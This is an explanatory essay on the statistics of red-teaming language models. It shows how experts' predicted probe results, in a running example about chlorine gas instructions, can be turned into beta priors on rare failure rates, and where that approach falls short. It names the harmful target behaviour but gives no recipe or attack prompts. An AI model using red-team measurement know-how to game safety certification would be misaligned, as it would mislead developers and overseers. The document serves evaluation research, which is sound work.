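# From predicted red-team results to priors on rare AI failure rates

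## Failure rates, red-team probes and why a prior is needed

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find inputs that make it behave harmfully. Developers red-team language models before release and publish the results as evidence that a model is safe enough to use. This works reasonably well for common kinds of misbehaviour, but a test that finds no failures is only weak evidence that the model has no rare ones.

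One possible remedy is to add what experts know. Before testing starts, the organisers ask people familiar with the model and the attacks how many failures they expect. A statistician converts their answers into a probability distribution over the model's underlying failure rate, then updates that distribution with the test results. When failures are rare and the rate that matters is the one among real users, whether to trust the result depends on four assumptions, which require some definitions first.

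### Failures, probes and two different rates

A *failure* is a model output or action that meets a fixed, stated definition of harmful behaviour. Even a concrete harm needs such a definition, because the same model gets different numbers depending on what is measured. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would give instructions for making chlorine gas. They used three measures: the probability of one particular sentence containing the recipe, the probability of a telltale ingredient within that sentence, and the probability that the ingredient appears anywhere in a freely sampled answer. In the chlorine gas example, we define a failure as an answer with usable instructions.

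A *probe* is one test input or one attempt by a red teamer, which a judge scores as failure or no failure. A *campaign* is a red-team exercise with many probes, and a *clean run* is a campaign with no failures. Language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, so an input that produces a failure once may not do so the next time. Jones and colleagues found that queries a model mostly refuses can still have a small chance of producing useful instructions. One probe therefore means one input with one sampled output.

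The *probe failure rate*, *p*, is the long-run share of probes, drawn in a stated way, that produce a failure. Red-teaming papers usually report such a figure as an "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions people draw from comparing these rates rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or poor measurement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the related point that a harm rate belongs jointly to the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. For example, a stricter judge who flags borderline answers raises *p* even though the model stays the same.

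The *deployed failure rate* is the long-run share of real uses that produce a failure. It is unlikely to equal the failure rate in red-team tests, because red teamers may repeatedly ask for chlorine gas and most users never do. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion uses a day, a deployed failure rate of one in a million still means a thousand failures daily.

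### What a clean run can show

Suppose a developer sends 520 chlorine gas probes and none fails. (520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests.) If every probe fails with probability *p*, and one result has no influence on another, then the chance that the first probe passes is 1 − *p*. The chance that the first two both pass is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that all *n* pass is

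(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a model that fails once in 1,000 probes, and a campaign of 520, this comes to 59.4%. Such a model passes the test more often than not. Kaur calls this chance the false-certification probability and works it out for a range of rates and campaign sizes:

| Probe failure rate | 520 probes | 2,100 probes | 10,000 probes | 100,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
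| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Getting the false-certification probability below 5% takes 299 probes when the failure rate is 1 in 100, about 2,995 when it is 1 in 1,000, and nearly 30,000 when it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's comparison has 2,100 probes.

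The same formula also gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run. Setting the chance of a clean run at 5% and solving for the rate gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication to use it, provided *n* exceeded 30. For 0 failures in 520 probes, Kaur gives the exact 95% upper bound as 0.57%, or about one in 174.

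That bound means that any failure rate above 0.57% would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 0.57%, because no one can calculate such a probability from the count alone.

Another of Kaur's calculations shows why a prior is needed. If someone thinks the model fails either once in 1,000 probes or once in 2,000, and gives each rate a 50% probability, a clean run of 520 probes multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, which lowers its probability to about 44%. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same run would cut the odds on the higher rate nearly fourteenfold. Clean runs are therefore good evidence about common failures, but a person's beliefs about rare ones after the test still depend mostly on their prior.

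### Priors, posteriors and the beta distribution

A *prior* is a person's probability distribution over an unknown rate before they see the test results, and the *posterior* is their distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying the weight on each possible rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. After *n* probes with no failures, the multiplier for a failure rate *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which greatly reduces the weight on high rates but barely changes the weight on tiny ones.

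Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, built prior assumptions about the software into their formulas. Ladkin (2005), citing the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini, reports that testing can make you confident that a program fails less than once in a million hours only if you start out with that level of confidence. Ladkin thought nobody could start out that confident, since even the best practice leaves a fault in every few thousand lines of code. Asking experts is an attempt to get some of that confidence from a source other than the test.

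The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. These act like counts of failures and passes from imaginary earlier probes. The curve's height at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and at a given mean, a larger *a* + *b* makes it narrower. After *r* failures in *n* probes, we add the failures to *a* and the passes to *b*, so Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

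Suppose the prior for the chlorine gas campaign is Beta(1, 999), as if someone had seen one failure in 1,000 earlier probes. Its mean is 0.1%, and 95% of its probability lies below 0.30%. After 520 probes without a failure, it becomes Beta(1, 1519), with a mean of 0.066% and 95% of its probability below 0.20%. One failure in those 520 probes would have given Beta(2, 1518), with a mean of 0.13%.

A developer who wants a neutral prior still has to choose one, because the standard "noninformative" priors give different results after zero events, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) showed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. For 520 clean probes, the flat prior Beta(1, 1) puts 95% of the posterior weight below 0.57%, while the equally respectable Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts it below 0.37%. Both are also strange starting points, since by symmetry they give even odds, before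 any testing, that the model hands over the recipe on more than half of all probes.

Winkler and colleagues worked through a medical case with the same structure. Radiologists try a new contrast agent on 167 patients and see no serious reactions. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, lowers the upper 95% point to 0.11%. The two upper limits differ sixteenfold for the same 167 patients, so the result depends heavily on who supplies the prior and on what grounds.

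A prior over the rate also implies predictions about the test. The *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities a person gives to each possible test result, with the unknown rate averaged out. To compute it, take each possible rate, work out the chance of *k* failures in *n* probes at that rate, and average those chances using the prior weights. With a beta prior the average has an exact form, the beta-binomial distribution:

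P(*k* failures in *n* probes) = C(*n*, *k*) × B(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) / B(*a*, *b*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to place *k* failures among *n* probes, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under a beta curve equal one. Elmore (2020), in *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables*, traces the model to a 1948 paper by Skellam and reports that it had been the gold standard for clustered yes/no data for much of the previous forty years.

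With the Beta(1, 999) prior and 520 probes, the formula gives a 66% chance of a clean run, 23% for one failure, 8% for two and 4% for three or more. For someone certain that the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chances are 59%, 31%, 8% and under 2%. The expected number of failures is 0.52 in both cases, but doubt about the rate makes clean runs and runs with three or more failures more likely. Because the spread of the predictions reflects this doubt, a statistician can hope to work back from an expert's predictions to a prior.

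### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The reasoning so far assumes that the model has a fixed failure rate *p* and that probes are independent given *p*. Nobody has ever observed such a rate, so putting a distribution over it needs justification. The standard justification comes from the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti and starts from the judgement that the order of the probe results doesn't matter.

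Probes are *exchangeable* for a person if their order makes no difference to the probability that person gives to a set of results. Someone who expects exactly one failure in 520 probes, and regards the probes as exchangeable, thinks the failure is as likely to come at probe 3 as at probe 400. Elmore uses the formal definition, in which shuffling the results in any way leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged.

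Exchangeable probes need not be independent. If a person thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, their probability that the first probe fails is the average of the two, about 0.5%. If it does fail, they become nearly sure of the higher rate, and their probability that the next probe fails almost doubles, to 0.99%. The results are dependent because each one is evidence about the rate. If the person already knew the true rate, one result would not change their probability for the next, which is what *independence given the rate* means.

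De Finetti proved that if a person regards a sequence of yes/no results as exchangeable, however long it runs, then their probabilities are exactly those of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown rate, treats the results as independent given that rate, and holds a prior over it. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), finds this remarkable because a purely subjective judgement that order doesn't matter leads a person to act as if objective chances were at work. The result can fail if the sequence can't be extended indefinitely. For example, if exactly one of two probes must fail, and each is equally likely to, their results are exchangeable, but no mixture of fixed rates can reproduce that pattern, and adding a third probe would break the exchangeability.

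A person who accepts exchangeability already has a prior, even if they have never written it down. But red teamers don't always work in a way that justifies assuming exchangeability, because they sometimes reuse a template that worked earlier. Kaur counts a hundred probes as a single trial if an expert adapts each one to the one before.

### Why ask about results and not about the rate

*elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025), a paper on a software package for getting priors from experts, distinguishes structural elicitation, which means asking about the statistical model's parameters, from *predictive elicitation*, which means asking about results the expert could observe. A structural question for the chlorine gas campaign would be "What rate are you 95% sure the true rate lies below?" A predictive one would be "How likely is it that 520 probes find no failures? One? Two? More?"

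Experts have seen the counts that campaigns end with, but never *p* itself. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, quotes a 1980 paper by Kadane and co-authors, which says of parameters that "even experienced observers have trouble answering questions on their beliefs about them." Predictions about counts can also be checked against the campaign's result.

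Estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is phrased. A reader commenting on the forum post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a passage in the underlying report where members of the public gave estimates of human extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. The reader wondered whether domain experts would show the same effect, which the passage doesn't establish. The result is still a good reason to be wary of asking anyone to estimate a rate of one in a million.

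The case for predictive elicitation is weaker here than in some other fields. Mikkola and colleagues note that a direct question can be justified for a simple yes/no process, because the rate is a long-run average of observable results. Winkler and colleagues likewise found it fairly easy to assess a prior mean and a percentile or two for such a rate. Direct questions are harder to justify for a regression with dozens of coefficients. The main remaining reasons to ask about counts are that the rate is tiny and that a campaign can check the answers.

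Asking about counts also creates extra work for the statistician, who must find a prior that would produce the experts' predictions. Bockting and Bürkner call this a *translation task*. More than one prior may produce the same predictions.

### The argument in four premises

The case for using experts' predictions as the basis of a prior on a rare failure rate goes like this:

1. **Experts predict probe results well.** When they give a clean run of 520 probes a 66% chance, clean runs happen about that often.
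2. **Those predictions determine the prior where it matters.** Any two priors that fit the predictions also agree closely about the very low rates on which the safety decision turns.
3. **Probes are independent given the rate.** The chance of a clean run really is (1 − *p*)^*n*, both when the statistician builds the prior and when the campaign's results update it.
4. **The probe failure rate is informative about the deployed failure rate.** Someone can state a relation between the two, a *linking assumption*, and defend it.

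These premises are meant to support the conclusion that the elicited prior is a defensible starting point for judging how often the model will fail in real use. In the chlorine gas case, a developer would begin with a few expert guesses about 520 probes, run the campaign, and end with a statement such as "there is a 95% chance that fewer than one in a million real uses will yield usable instructions".

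## How predicted counts are turned into a prior

An expert who knows a model well could describe her beliefs about how often it fails on chlorine gas probes in two ways. She could say that the failure rate has an even chance of being below 1 in 4,800, and that she is 95% sure it is below 1 in 97. Or she could say that a campaign of 500 probes has a 70% chance of finding no failures, and that she expects one failure on average. The same prior, Beta(0.2, 100), fits both descriptions.

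As Bockting and Bürkner point out, when the answers are about the rate, the statistician only has to do a *fitting task*, which here means choosing *a* and *b* so that the beta curve has the stated median and 95% point. Answers about counts also require the translation task.

### The equation behind the translation

For a prior of any shape, the predictive probability of *k* failures in *n* probes is

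P(*k*) = ∫ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) × π(*p*) d*p*, with *p* running from 0 to 1.

Here π(*p*) is the prior density at rate *p*. The terms before it give the binomial probability of *k* failures at that rate if the probes are independent, and the integral averages that probability over the prior.

Elicitation runs this calculation backwards. The expert supplies P(*k*), the statistician assumes the binomial part, and π is the unknown. Mikkola and colleagues note that this makes the formula a Fredholm integral equation of the first kind, a textbook example of an ill-posed problem, which nobody can solve reliably without adding an assumption about π. The statistician can assume that π is smooth, but more often picks a family of curves with a few adjustable parameters and finds those numbers instead of a whole curve. For a failure rate, the family is nearly always the beta,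 which has two parameters.

The expert's answers also mix two kinds of uncertainty, which Mikkola and colleagues list as a difficulty with asking about results. She doesn't know the rate, and even if she did, she couldn't know how the probes would turn out. In this example the two are easy to separate. If she were certain that the rate was 1 in 500, she would still expect one failure on average, but she would give a clean run only a 37% chance (0.998^500). The gap between 37% and her 70% comes entirely from doubt about the rate. She thinks the model will probably never give out the recipe, but that if it does, it will probably do so several times. Her two answers imply an average of about 3.3 failures (1/0.3) among campaigns that find any.

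### The example worked by hand

A beta prior has two unknowns, *a* and *b*, and the expert has given two answers. The expected number of failures is *na*/(*a* + *b*), and she says it is 1 when *n* is 500, so *a* + *b* = 500*a* and *b* = 499*a*.

Now take the clean run. The beta-binomial formula gives its probability as B(*a*, *b* + *n*)/B(*a*, *b*), and when *b* is much larger than *a* this is very close to

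P(0) ≈ (*b*/(*b* + *n*))^*a*.

Putting in *b* = 499*a* and *n* = 500 leaves roughly (*a*/(*a* + 1))^*a*, which has only one unknown. Trying a few values is enough to solve it:

| *a* | *b* | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 79% |

The prior is therefore about Beta(0.2, 100), which has a mean of 0.2/100.2, or about 0.002. Under this prior, the exact formula gives a 69.8% chance of a clean run and an expected count of 0.998. These are close enough to the predicted values, since those are guesses.

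If the campaign then finds no failures, the update adds 500 passes to *b*, and the posterior is Beta(0.2, 600). The expert's mean estimate falls from 1 failure in 500 probes to 0.2/600.2, or about 1 in 3,000, with a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.17%. With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), the mean after the same result would have been 1 in 502.

Much of that difference comes from the 70% chance the expert gave a clean run. If she had still expected one failure on average but had said 60%, the same steps would give about Beta(0.42, 209), and the mean after a clean run would be 1 in 1,700. If she had said 80%, the mean would be 1 in 6,100. Few people could say with confidence whether their own probability was 60% or 80%, yet the choice changes the final estimate by a factor of more than three.

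Experts may also misjudge the average. Mikkola and colleagues cite strong evidence that when a distribution is highly skewed, people's estimates of its mean fall closer to its median. The expert's distribution of counts is highly skewed, with a median of zero. Asking "if there are any failures, how many?" only partly helps, because under Beta(0.2, 100) the mean of that count is 3.3 and the median is 2. If an expert answered 2, the overall average would fall to 0.6, the fitted prior would become about Beta(0.37, 308), and the mean after a clean run would be 1 in 2,200. In this case, the error makes the final estimate more cautious, even though it lowers the prior mean.

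Some pairs of answers don't fit any prior. Someone who expects one failure on average in 500 trials but gives a clean run a 30% chance has contradicted herself, because every prior with a mean failure rate of 1 in 500 gives a clean run at least a 37% chance. Answers are worth checking for this kind of contradiction before anyone fits a curve to them.

After fitting a prior, the statistician can show the expert what else it implies. Beta(0.2, 100) gives a 12% chance of exactly one failure in the 500 probes, 6% for two, 4% for three and 9% for four or more, including about 2% for ten or more. If the expert thinks 2% is far too high for ten or more failures, then either one of her original answers was wrong or a beta distribution doesn't fit her beliefs.

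### Older methods for a single rate

Statisticians have been working on priors for a single rate since the 1960s. In 1967, Robert Winkler, who later co-wrote the contrast-agent example, compared four methods of eliciting such priors. *Facilitated Prior Elicitation with the Wolfram CDF*, by Kahle, Stamey and colleagues, lists what each method requires from the expert.

In the method of *hypothetical future samples*, the expert states her mean for the rate, imagines seeing a set of results, and states her mean again. The size of the change shows how firmly she held her original view. Suppose she starts at 1 in 500 and says she would move to 1 in 3,000 after 500 clean probes. For a beta prior, 500 clean probes multiply the mean by (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + 500). Her mean fell to one sixth of its original value, so *a* + *b* must be 100. A mean of 1 in 500 then gives *a* = 0.2, which is the same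 prior as before.

The *equivalent prior sample* method is more direct and takes no algebra. The expert gives her mean and says how many probes' worth of evidence her knowledge amounts to. An answer of "1 in 500, and about 100 probes" also gives *a* + *b* = 100. But it is hard to see how anyone would know that her experience was worth 100 probes and not 300.

Winkler's other two methods use estimates of the rate itself, either its percentiles or its most likely value and the two values half as likely. The second method doesn't work for rare failures of the kind in this example, because when *a* is below 1, the beta curve has no peak and climbs without limit as the rate approaches zero. Kahle and colleagues use a most likely value and a percentile, and avoid this problem by assuming that *a* and *b* are both above 1, which excludes Beta(0.2, 100). Even with that assumption, they found that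 some pairs of answers match no beta prior and others match two.

Chaloner and Duncan (1983), in *Assessment of a Beta Prior Distribution*, asked about counts alone. Their computer program questioned the user about the most likely result and gave feedback along the way. Lecture notes from a Madrid university, UC3M's *The prior distribution* (2009), describe the questions: what is the most likely number of successes in *n* trials, and how much less likely is one more, or one fewer? (A "success" here is whatever the analyst is counting, so for red teaming it means a failure.) If the most likely count is *x*, the beta-binomial distribution gives

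P(*x* + 1)/P(*x*) = (*n* − *x*)(*a* + *x*) / [(*x* + 1)(*b* + *n* − *x* − 1)]

P(*x* − 1)/P(*x*) = *x*(*b* + *n* − *x*) / [(*n* − *x* + 1)(*a* + *x* − 1)].

The expert supplies the two ratios on the left, and the statistician solves for *a* and *b*.

For rare failures, the most likely count is zero. No count is one lower, so the second equation can't be used. The statistician has to replace it with another comparison, such as two failures against none. Suppose the expert says that one failure is a sixth as likely as none, and two failures a twelfth as likely as none. Solving for the parameters gives about Beta(0.2, 101), which is very close to the original prior.

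But small changes in her answers to these questions can change the prior a lot. If she says a fifteenth instead of a twelfth, the prior becomes Beta(0.26, 290), and the mean rate drops from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,100. If she says a tenth, *b* is negative, so no beta prior fits her answers. Experts probably can't reliably tell a tenth from a twelfth when comparing two unlikely outcomes.

Gavasakar (1988), in *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution*, used a simulation with an explicit model of errors in experts' answers to test how sensitive two methods are to those errors. One was Chaloner and Duncan's method, and the other was a new method based on the statistician I. J. Good's "device of imaginary results". In Good's device, the expert says what she would conclude from results that haven't happened, and the statistician works backwards to the prior that would justify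 her conclusion. Winkler's hypothetical future samples rely on the same idea. Chaloner and Duncan's method appeared to be more sensitive to errors in the answers than the new method.

The chlorine gas example supports the same conclusion. Saying a tenth instead of a twelfth is a 20% error, and it leaves no valid prior. In the imaginary-results question, an error of the same size, such as saying 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 3,000 after a clean run, only changes the prior from Beta(0.2, 100) to Beta(0.25, 125). This is one case worked by hand, and it favours the imaginary-results question partly because the answer to that question is the same quantity the campaign will later be used to estimate.

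Sensitivity matters because precise answers are rare. *Elicitation of a beta prior for bayesian inference in clinical trials* (2008) reports that medical investigators can seldom state such quantities precisely, calls this a critical and often ignored issue, and also uses simulations to study the effect of imprecise answers. There is no obvious reason why red teamers would do better. One simple defence is to ask more questions than there are unknowns. The answers will then disagree slightly, and Mikkola and colleagues report that a compromise fitted to all the answers may well represent the expert more faithfully than an exact fit to only two.

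### General methods

All these methods depend on the beta-binomial formula. Manderson and Goudie (2024), in *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors*, note that translating predictions into a prior is straightforward with such a formula, because the predictions determine the prior's parameters, but that it is generally unclear how to do this for models without a convenient formula. A red-team analyst could easily need such a model, such as one where the failure rate depends on the language of the request and the length of the conversation. Several groups have therefore developed methods that use a computer search instead of algebra and work for almost any model.

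Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, have the expert divide the possible results into cells and give a probability for each. For the chlorine gas campaign, the cells could be zero, one, two, three, and four or more failures, and her answers might be 70%, 15%, 6%, 4% and 5%. The statistician chooses a family of priors in advance, and the computer searches that family for the prior whose predictions best match her answers.

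Hartmann and colleagues treat those answers as noisy data. They assume that the expert's stated probabilities scatter around the prior's predictions according to a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution for sets of probabilities that sum to one. A number called α controls the amount of scatter, and high values mean a close match. Its estimate is roughly

α ≈ (number of cells − 1) / (2 × KL),

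where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prior's predictions are from the expert's answers. With the five answers above, α is about 110 for Beta(0.2, 100). For someone certain that the rate is exactly 1 in 500, it is about 6.5. An analyst who had chosen an unsuitable family would therefore get a warning in the form of a low α, which the older methods don't provide.

They also prove that as the cells become finer, the search finds the expert's true prior, as long as that prior belongs to the chosen family and no two members of the family make identical predictions. In a test with six unknown parameters, about ten cells were enough. The proof assumes the expert can give a sensible probability for every cell, however narrow, which gets harder as the number of cells grows.

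Manderson and Goudie's method starts from a complete target distribution for the results. They recommend asking the expert for a few quantiles and fitting a standard distribution through them. The method then searches for the prior whose predictions come closest to that target. To measure closeness, it takes the difference between the predicted and target cumulative probabilities at each possible result, squares it, and averages over the target distribution. An alternative measure, based on the Anderson–Darling test, divides each squared difference by *T*(1 − *T*), where *T* is the target's cumulative probability. This gives more weight to the tails, including unlikely results such as ten or more failures. Both measures lead to the same prior if the chosen family of priors can match the target exactly.

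Manderson and Goudie want a method to be faithful to the target, to pick out a single prior, and to give the same prior each time it runs. Very different priors can lead to practically the same predictions, so picking out a single one takes an extra rule, which is to prefer the prior with the larger spread. The search first minimises the mismatch alone, then balances mismatch against spread, with a weight the analyst has to choose. For an unknown failure rate it seems sensible to prefer the less confident prior, but that preference comes from the statistician and was never expressed by the expert.

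Bockting and Bürkner's software package, elicito, is the most general of the three. It accepts statements about parameters, about results, or about anything that the analyst can calculate from them. For the chlorine gas campaign, it would go through the following loop:

1. Start with a guess at the prior, say Beta(1, 999).
2. Draw a few hundred failure rates from it.
3. Simulate a campaign of 500 probes at each rate.
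4. Calculate the quantities the expert gave, here the share of clean runs and the average number of failures.
5. Measure how far they are from her answers.
6. Adjust *a* and *b* slightly in the direction that reduces the gap, and repeat, typically several hundred times.

The measure of the gap in step 5 is the loss function:

*L*(λ) = Σ *w*ₘ × *D*ₘ(*t*ₘ(λ), *t̂*ₘ).

Here λ stands for the prior's parameters, *t̂*ₘ is the expert's *m*th answer, *t*ₘ(λ) is the simulated version of that answer, *D*ₘ measures the distance between them, and *w*ₘ is a weight. The weights can matter a good deal. Beta(1, 999) implies a 66.6% chance of a clean run and an average of 0.5 failures, while the expert said 70% and 1. The squared gaps are about 0.001 and 0.25, so with equal weights the clean-run answer would at first have almost no effect on the fit, because one quantity is a probability and the other is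 a count. A weight of about 200 on the clean-run answer would balance the two at the start. In their own worked example, Bockting and Bürkner give one answer ten times the weight of the others.

Counts also complicate step 6, which uses gradient descent. This requires calculating how the loss responds to a tiny change in *a* or *b*, but simulated counts change in jumps, so elicito replaces them with a smooth approximation. None of this is necessary for a single rate with a beta prior, because the exact formula takes a few lines of arithmetic.

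elicito can also drop the assumption that the prior belongs to a named family. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, describe how. A normalizing flow is a neural network that bends a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into a more complicated one, and the loop adjusts the network's weights in place of *a* and *b*. The price is that the expert has to supply more information, because the family no longer fills in what she leaves out.

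| Method | What the expert supplies | Assumed shape of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical future samples | Her mean rate, before and after imaginary results | Beta |
| Equivalent prior sample | Her mean rate, and how many probes her knowledge is worth | Beta |
| Chaloner and Duncan | The most likely count, and how likely nearby counts are by comparison | Beta |
| Hartmann and colleagues | A probability for each cell of possible results | Any family chosen in advance |
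| Manderson and Goudie | Quantiles of the results, which the statistician extends to a full distribution | Any family chosen in advance, with ties going to the wider prior |
| elicito | Any mix of statements about results or parameters | A chosen family, or a free form learned by a neural network |

Most of these methods assume a shape for the prior, which may not match what people believe. Real beliefs can have heavy tails or more than one peak. In *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC*, Hahn argues that statisticians adopted priors like the beta mainly because they made the arithmetic easy, and that modern simulation methods have made this unnecessary. Hahn cites a 1971 study by Staël von Holstein, which found some evidence of people trying to express distributions outside the beta family. Some of them may have just made mistakes. But a program that makes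 people correct any answer that conflicts with their earlier ones treats mistakes and real non-beta beliefs the same way, and if the first answer was the mistake, it will make the later ones wrong too.

Hahn's alternative is to divide the possible rates into intervals and ask how likely each is compared with every other. Ten intervals would require 45 comparisons, all about the rate itself. For failures this rare, that loses the main advantage of asking about counts, which is avoiding direct judgments about the rate.

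### Checking the prior against imagined results

A developer who elicits a prior from an expert will report the posterior, so it makes sense to ask whether the expert would agree with it. Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024), in *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, call this agreement prior-posterior coherence and argue that existing methods never test for it. If the expert accepts the data and the rules of probability but rejects the posterior, the prior can't have represented her beliefs.

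For the chlorine gas campaign the check is easy. After *r* failures in *n* probes, the posterior mean is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Beta(0.2, 100) therefore commits the expert to these estimates:

| Imagined result | Mean failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No failures in 100 probes | 1 in 1,000 |
| No failures in 500 probes | 1 in 3,000 |
| One failure in 500 probes | 1 in 500 |
| Five failures in 500 probes | 1 in 115 |
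| No failures in 2,000 probes | 1 in 10,500 |

Suppose she looks at the second row and says that 1 in 3,000 is far too optimistic, and that she would still estimate a rate of about 1 in 1,000 after 500 clean probes. That is half her original estimate of 1 in 500, so *a* + *b* must be 500 and *a* must be 1. But Beta(1, 499) gives a clean run only a 50% chance, and she said 70%, so she has to change at least one of her three answers. Without the check, the developer would have published a rate about a third of the expert's actual estimate.

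Ouyang and colleagues go further and build the prior from such judgements. The expert sees a series of imaginary datasets and gives her best estimate after each one. The statistician then finds the prior whose posterior means come closest to those estimates. The root mean square of the remaining differences measures how incoherent the answers were. The expert never has to state a probability or say how certain she is, and she learns which of her answers don't fit the rest.

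They tried this with ten clinicians connected with stroke rehabilitation. The unknown quantity was the change over a year in the average distance patients could walk in six minutes. Each clinician received 16 scenarios, one with no data and the others with observed changes between −30 and +30 metres in samples of 10, 30 or 100 patients. At first the answers were not very coherent. The clinicians' typical gaps ranged from 1.2 to 21.7 metres, and only three were below 3 metres. The clinician with the largest gap seemed to have misunderstood the task.

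The researchers then sent everyone feedback, with the rule of thumb that an estimate should lie between what you believed without data and what the data show, and closer to the data when the sample is larger. Seven clinicians revised their answers, this time seeing all 16 at once. Of the five who had started with gaps of 6 metres or more, four got below 4 metres. The seven clinicians' inferred priors changed only modestly, except for those of the clinician who had misunderstood.

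The improvement is hard to interpret because the clinicians had just read what a consistent answer looks like, and some said they felt pressured to revise. They may have thought harder about what they believed or followed the rule of thumb. Ouyang and colleagues didn't compare their priors with those from any other method. They point out that comparing coherence would be meaningless, since their procedure picks the most coherent prior by construction.

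They also worked only with an average that follows a bell curve, and say that other kinds of outcome need further work. A failure rate would at least need a different measure of the gap. Rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a root mean square would be dominated by scenarios with many failures and would barely reflect the disagreement in the example above. Comparing the logarithms of the rates would be one way to avoid this.

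Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for a credible prior. The most coherent clinician in their study was almost certain at first that nothing had changed over the year, and completely certain after revising, with a gap of zero. An expert equally sure that a model's failure rate was zero would also pass the coherence check perfectly, and no number of failures in testing would change her estimate.

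## What predicted counts leave open about rare rates

The expert in the chlorine gas example gave a 70% chance that 500 probes would find no failures, and an average of one failure. The statistician could turn these answers into Beta(0.2, 100) only because he had decided in advance to consider only beta distributions. But the second premise requires any two priors that fit her answers, whatever their shape, to agree closely about very low rates.

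### What the predictions determine

Some algebra shows why they needn't agree. Call the average of *p* under a prior its first moment, *m*₁, the average of *p*² its second moment, *m*₂, and so on. In a campaign of two probes, the chance that both pass is the average of (1 − *p*)², which is 1 − 2*m*₁ + *m*₂. The chance of exactly one failure is 2*m*₁ − 2*m*₂, and the chance of two is *m*₂. Two priors with the same *m*₁ and *m*₂ therefore make identical predictions about two probes, even if they differ in other ways.

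The same holds for *n* probes. The binomial term C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) expands into powers of *p* no higher than *n*, so its average over the prior depends only on the prior's first *n* moments. The full set of predictions for *n* probes is enough to solve for those moments but gives no other information about the prior.

*An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) derives that the flat prior makes every count from 0 to *n* equally likely before any testing. With three probes, it therefore gives a 25% chance each to zero, one, two and three failures. A prior that allows only two rates, 21.1% and 78.9%, with even odds between them, gives exactly the same four probabilities. The predictions first differ at four probes, where the chance of no failures is 20% under the flat prior and 19.4% under the two-rate prior.

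Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, encountered the same integral in genetics. They used counts of how often each gene was grouped with a reference set over *m* rounds of clustering to estimate the distribution of underlying rates across genes. They report that *m* rounds determine only the first *m* moments of that distribution, even with unlimited genes. The usual remedy is to assume that the distribution has a standard form, such as the beta, or is concentrated on a small number of points. Henry Teicher proved in 1963 that *m* trials can recover a distribution on *K* points if and only if *m* is at least 2*K* − 1. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) also states that a finite number of trials may not identify an unrestricted distribution.

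Five hundred moments are plenty for common failures but may be too few for rare ones. According to *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017), the first *t* moments are enough to recover a distribution to within an earth mover's distance of order 1/*t*. That distance is how far, on average, you would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. With *t* = 500 it is about 0.002, up to a constant factor, which is small enough to tell whether a model fails on 10% or 30% of probes. But in the chlorine gas case, the rates that a release decision is likely to depend on all lie between 0 and 0.002.

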